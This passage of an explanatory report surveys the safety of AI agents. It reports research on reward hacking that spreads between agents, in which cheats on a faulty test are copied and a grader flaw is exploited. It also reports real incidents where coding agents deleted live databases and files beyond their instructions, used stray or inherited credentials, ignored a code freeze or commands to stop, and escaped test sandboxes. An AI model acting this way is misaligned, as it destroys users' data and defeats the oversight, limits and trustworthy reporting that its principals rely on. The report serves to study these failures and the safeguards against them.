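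LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions, but it still failed 99% of the misleading questions for which it had retrieved the remark. When a new remark arrives, Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMEM, immediately decides which old memories it invalidates. This raised GPT-4o mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, on requests such as planning a commute, CUPMEM scored only 32% to 43%, while Gemini scored 55% to 71% without it.

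Deleting old memories by date can fail because a note's date may differ from the date of the fact it records. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry and an outdated note about a meeting room. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note but always followed one that looked newer and more credible than the calendar. Resolving the conflict before it reached the model restored nearly perfect accuracy at all four model sizes. However, *StaleBench* (2026) points out that a system can overwrite an old memory only if it detects that both statements describe the same fact.

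### Tools, workflows and saved skills

An agent that writes a tool for one job may reuse it on another where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive, then one that might contain a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent skipped a check when using it.

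Agents were also poor at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time.

A workflow can become less safe even if each step looks harmless. In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise a coding agent's work. The workflow it found generated three answers and had a model choose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

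Some agents save whole procedures as written skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a Git hook that sends private settings files to an outside address. (A Git hook is a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code.) The agent saves this as its standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks only for the usual hooks, and the agent again installs one that sends out the private files.

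The researchers gave each agent alternating harmful and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except its saved skills and gave it new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations then caused harm in the new tasks. Every combination used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates may differ for other models.

### Learning to satisfy the measure

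An agent that learns from a score learns whatever raises the score, which can include exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. This is called reward hacking. Suppose the disk agent earns a reward when a monitoring program reports disk use below 90%, but the program ignores one folder. The agent can earn the same reward by deleting junk or by moving files into that folder. If moving files is quicker, the agent will learn to do that, and the disk will stay as full as before.

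Shao and colleagues produced a similar effect with memories alone. They gave seven models records of past actions and their ratings in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With these records, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but was wrong for the new case in 71.8% of trials on average, compared with none without the records. In a longer simulation, a service agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and then began giving refunds too freely.

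Agents can also learn such behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong.

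Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents shared a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The figures below come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
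| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

A single accepted cheat had the same effect on two other OpenAI models. It raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

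Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When one sentence told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given that sentence. But a teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

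In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

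Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but Google DeepMind saw one arise on its own. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. A real incident involving OpenAI's agents provides weaker evidence. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the agents that found the message board where others shared exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

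### How much the safeguards help

Most of the safeguards that researchers have tried recover only part of the lost safety. The first four rows below come from Shao and colleagues and the last from Mao and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training after self-training | Safe responses | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
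| Telling the agent that memories are for reference only | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Telling the agent to check outside code for danger | Malicious projects refused | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| A safety instruction in the workflow's selection step | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Checking skills when the agent saves and retrieves them | Harmless tasks that ended in harm | 1.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% |

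Mao and colleagues' safeguard uses a model to find unsafe steps in a new skill, deletes them, and retires skills that later cause harm. With it, the agent completed 40.7% of new tasks, down from 53.3%. With a gentler version, the agent completed 52.0% and caused harm in 5.3%. SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules, did about as well in the same test, with 60.0% completed and harm in 4.7%. Each safeguard was tested on 150 tasks, so these two harm rates differ by only one task.

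Safety instructions can also work after fine-tuning if they shape the start of the response. When the fine-tuned Llama had to begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Hahm and colleagues therefore had a language model propose other openings and kept the one that best balanced refusal and success. On average, this raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points.

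Early warnings worked best against the spread of cheating. When one teammate had cheated and nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never receives the "accepted" label that makes it spread.

Retesting after every change is the closest equivalent to Gordon's reverification, but it samples the agent's behaviour instead of searching all of it. Regular tests would have revealed Absolute-Zero's gradual decline, but the refund agent started behaving badly within the ten rounds between one test and the next. An agent that updates its memory after every task would need a test after every task, or a way to hold back each update until it passes a test.

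### Why a training step has no simple proof

Gordon could prove that deleting a transition is safe because deletion only removes possible behaviour. No one appears to have found an equally general rule for neural networks. Each weight affects the response to many inputs, so even setting one to zero can make the network do something new. A property such as "refuses harmful requests" is also hard to define exactly for every possible text.

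Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a partial substitute. Before any new training, their method looks for a region *T* around the current weights in which every setting θ′ meets a requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*.

Here φ measures the error on input *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over the inputs, and δ is the largest acceptable average. If training produces weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside.

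Suppose a network has one weight *w* and blocks a deletion when *w* × *n* ≥ 1, where *n* is the number of files without a copy. It blocks every harmful deletion as long as *w* is at least 1. If training lowers *w* from 2 to 0.8, the method raises it to 1. The correction works regardless of the data or training method that produced the change.

With many weights, finding the largest such region is intractable, so the method uses simpler shapes that it can certify. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a language model to other languages, but not on agents that plan. The guarantee also concerns an average estimated from a sample of inputs, so a model that fails to refuse one harmful request in a thousand could satisfy it. An invariance property, by contrast, forbids even one violation.

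Another approach is to prove that an update changed the weights by no more than a declared limit. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes short cryptographic proofs of this and tests them on GPT-2. But a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. If *L* is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the weights, an update of size ε can change the output by up to *L*ε, and for a large network that bound may be too loose to be useful.

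A run-time monitor avoids this problem because its rules don't depend on the weights, but it still has to account for any new tools the agent writes. If the disk agent saves its clean-up routine as a script called *tidy*, a rule that blocks the delete command won't stop the script unless the monitor also checks what the script does.

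## Permissions, confirmations and backups in deployed agents

A monitor that looks for the delete command may miss a script called *tidy* that deletes files, but file permissions apply whatever the script is called. If the account running the script has no right to delete the files, the operating system blocks the deletion. Engineers developed permissions, separate test systems, sandboxes, confirmation before destructive actions, delayed deletion and backups to cope with careless staff and faulty programs. These safeguards can still work when the plan, the monitor and the language model are all wrong. They limit how much a bad choice can destroy or let people undo it, but they don't improve the agent's choices.

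### A test job that deleted a live database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. In April 2026 it lost its live database to Cursor, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. This is the sequence of events according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
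2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
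5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest one Crane could still use was three months old.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict the tokens. Crane writes that they couldn't, so each token had full powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious to someone creating one. Both agree that this token could delete the live volume. A narrower one might not have helped, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, and a token for managing live domains has to work on the live system.

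Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the database two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery. In the meantime, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old backup, while Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

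When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. Cursor or Anthropic might have clarified this, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when the data was recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

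### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its current job needs. This limits the damage from any wrong plan. If the PocketOS agent's token had only allowed it to manage domains, the agent could still have decided to delete the volume, but Railway's system would have rejected the request.

Limits on an agent's permissions fail if the agent uses a stray credential or one borrowed from a person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it started work on a bug in December 2025. This access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and one of Amazon's cloud services went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

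Some jobs also need dangerous permissions. The disk agent can't free space without permission to delete something. Its owner could limit deletion to the downloads folder, but would have to know in advance that nothing valuable was there. An agent limited to predefined tools can still use one on the wrong target. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for agents, because it offers only such tools, is therefore too strong.

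Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than removing its permission to do it. In July 2025, a company founder was using Replit's coding agent during a freeze on code and actions, and had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent ran destructive commands anyway, deleted his live database, and then reported that it had done so without permission. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the database. Giving it read-only access during the freeze would have enforced the same rule. Wang and colleagues describe the incident but do not report what the founder recovered.

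Separating test systems from live ones limits the damage from mistakes made during testing, but any connection between the two can remove that protection. At PocketOS the connection was the token, and in a case from September 2026 it was a set of links between folders.

### The copy that led back to the originals

In a Reddit post that is no longer online, a developer described losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had asked the agent to make and test its corrections in copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last required rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

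*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the live files in those folders. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them in the old mirror.

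The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Other Reddit users suggested recovery software, but neither account mentions any recovered files. The developer is the only source for the story, and Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

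Nothing checked whether each folder really belonged to the mirror. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a similar layer, limits which files and networks a program can use. If a sandbox had let the script write only inside the mirror, and had checked where each junction led, the originals would have survived. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

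A sandbox doesn't protect anything inside it. An agent that edits a project needs write access to the project's files, so it can ruin them. Agents can also escape from sandboxes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers a series of escapes from test sandboxes that summer, several of which involved an unintended opening, such as internet access or a configuration error.

### Asking a person first

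Requiring confirmation limits a different failure, in which the agent is about to misuse a permission it has. It works only if the request reaches a person who reads it and can recognise the danger.

Some systems lack a confirmation step where it matters. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial company that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation before it deleted a project, but its API, the interface for programs, accepted the PocketOS agent's command at once. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. However, an agent could also type the name, and could complete the email confirmation if it can read the user's inbox.

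People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a week, and one of them is harmful. Reading each for five seconds takes 83 minutes. If only ten of the actions are irreversible, reviewing those alone takes less than a minute. Wang and colleagues warn that people can start approving requests without checking them. They describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

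Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the confirmation request doesn't mention the harm. The Windows developer had asked for a new mirror, so he would probably have agreed to "Delete the old mirror?", but he would have been very unlikely to agree to delete 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the mirror. A request with those counts would have required a separate program to follow the junctions and count the files before the script ran, because the agent's own estimate would have repeated its mistake.

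Users can't always stop an agent once it has started. An agent built on OpenClaw kept deleting emails from the inbox of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite her repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200.

### Time to change one's mind

With delayed deletion, the system hides data and removes it only after a waiting period. This helps when a mistake is obvious soon afterwards, even if nobody could have prevented it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used removed them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to its API and to backup deletion.

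The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than it takes somebody to notice the deletion. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough for a company whose customers were collecting cars on Saturday morning, but too short for an office that is empty at weekends.

Other commands can bypass the delay. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork also deleted about 15 years of family photographs when a user asked it to tidy a desktop. According to Docker's *Coding agent horror stories*, the user had given permission to delete only temporary Office files. He recovered the photographs because Apple's iCloud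 service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Delayed deletion conflicts with the disk agent's goal. Files in the recycle bin still take up space, so moving the papers there leaves the disk 94% full. The agent then has a reason to empty the bin, which removes the protection. The agent's account therefore must not be able to shorten the delay.

### Backups the agent cannot touch

A backup helps only if it is recent, out of the agent's reach and in working order. The backups in the PocketOS incident failed the first two conditions. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume as the database, so one command removed access to both, and the backup that remained was three months old. If a company makes a backup every *T* hours and a deletion is equally likely at any time, the deletion destroys an average of *T*/2 hours of work. A daily backup would have cut PocketOS's expected loss to half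 a day.

The developer's Git repository had the same weakness as the backups in the volume. It kept old versions of his files, but it was on the same disk and the script could write to it.

A Swedish case from October 2026 illustrates the third condition. The finished edit of a series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* was deleted from the server of its production company, Mastiff. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources blamed an AI agent that Mastiff had given access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

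TV4's programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that this did not rule out all use of AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The agent's role therefore remains an allegation by unnamed sources. There is also no reliable account of what task led to the deletion.

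No one disputes that the backup failed. Whoever or whatever caused the deletion, that failure turned it into months of delay. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Periodically restoring a backup as a test is the way to find such a fault before anyone needs the data.

Backups can't reverse effects outside the system. They won't retrieve 45,000 customer records that have already left a company. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place.

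### The 1994 scenario and the real cases

Weld and Etzioni's imagined robot deleted the only copy of some papers while cleaning a disk. The September case also involved a clean-up job and valuable files with no other current copy, but the causes were different. The robot destroyed the papers because nobody had told it to spare them. Replit's user, however, had declared a freeze, PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and the Windows developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone.

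The robot also had an accurate description of what its delete command would do. The Windows script treated junctions as ordinary folders, and the PocketOS agent, if its explanation is right, was wrong about the scope of its command. Weld and Etzioni's planner might have allowed both deletions, because it tests an action against the agent's own description of the effects. It would have stopped the Replit deletion, where the agent only had to apply a rule it already had. A backup the agent could not access would have limited the loss in all three cases, even if nobody had foreseen the particular mistake.

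### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues sort such cases by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026. They searched these by product name, tag and title and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 records that didn't involve a real agent, described no actual failure or harm, or were unrelated to interaction between an agent and people.

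The categories came from a random 200 of the remaining 695 incidents and went through more than sixteen revisions. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test whether they agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.74 and 0.93 on the failure modes.

They also coded an incident's autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed. One incident can involve several failure modes.

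| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 81 | 36 |
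| Boundary violation | It goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
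| No effective repair | People can't undo the action or put it right | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the agent's role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 5 |

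The study's definition of an agent covers much more than planning agents, including voice assistants and companion chatbots. Only 242 of the 695 incidents involved high autonomy.

Wang and colleagues mainly find that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model. In the PocketOS case, for example, the same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made through Railway's dashboard but took effect immediately if made through its API, and a better model would not have changed that. The researchers conclude that lowering autonomy or adding an approval step is not enough, since all twelve failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy.

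However, the finding comes from comparing reports of different incidents, not from running one model under different settings. The reports also rarely gave consistent details of approval rules, background operation or the range of permitted actions, so the researchers used only two levels of autonomy. The evidence is therefore thinnest on the settings that their conclusion concerns.

### What incident collections leave out

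Some incident database entries are misleading. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss", although Railway restored the data. The AI Incident Database's entry does mention the recovery.

Many incidents are in neither collection. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one collection with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. If incidents had entered the two collections independently, that overlap would suggest a total of about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53, but together the collections held 30. The true number is probably higher than 53, because both collections rely on press coverage and tend to include the same prominent cases. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their own search had passed over and found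 23 that belonged in the study.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky agents are, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose one agent has caused 20 reported deletions in ten million runs and another has caused five in one million. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second is two and a half times as likely to delete something in a given run. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between their counts. Of the 60 cases with no timely intervention, 54 were high-autonomy, but this doesn't show that autonomy makes such failures more common.

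Collections of reported harms also provide little evidence of how well safeguards work, because there is usually no harm to report when a permission blocks a deletion or a user restores a file from the recycle bin. Measuring the safeguards' benefit would require records that only the operators of these systems have, such as how many agent deletions Railway's customers cancel within the 48 hours.
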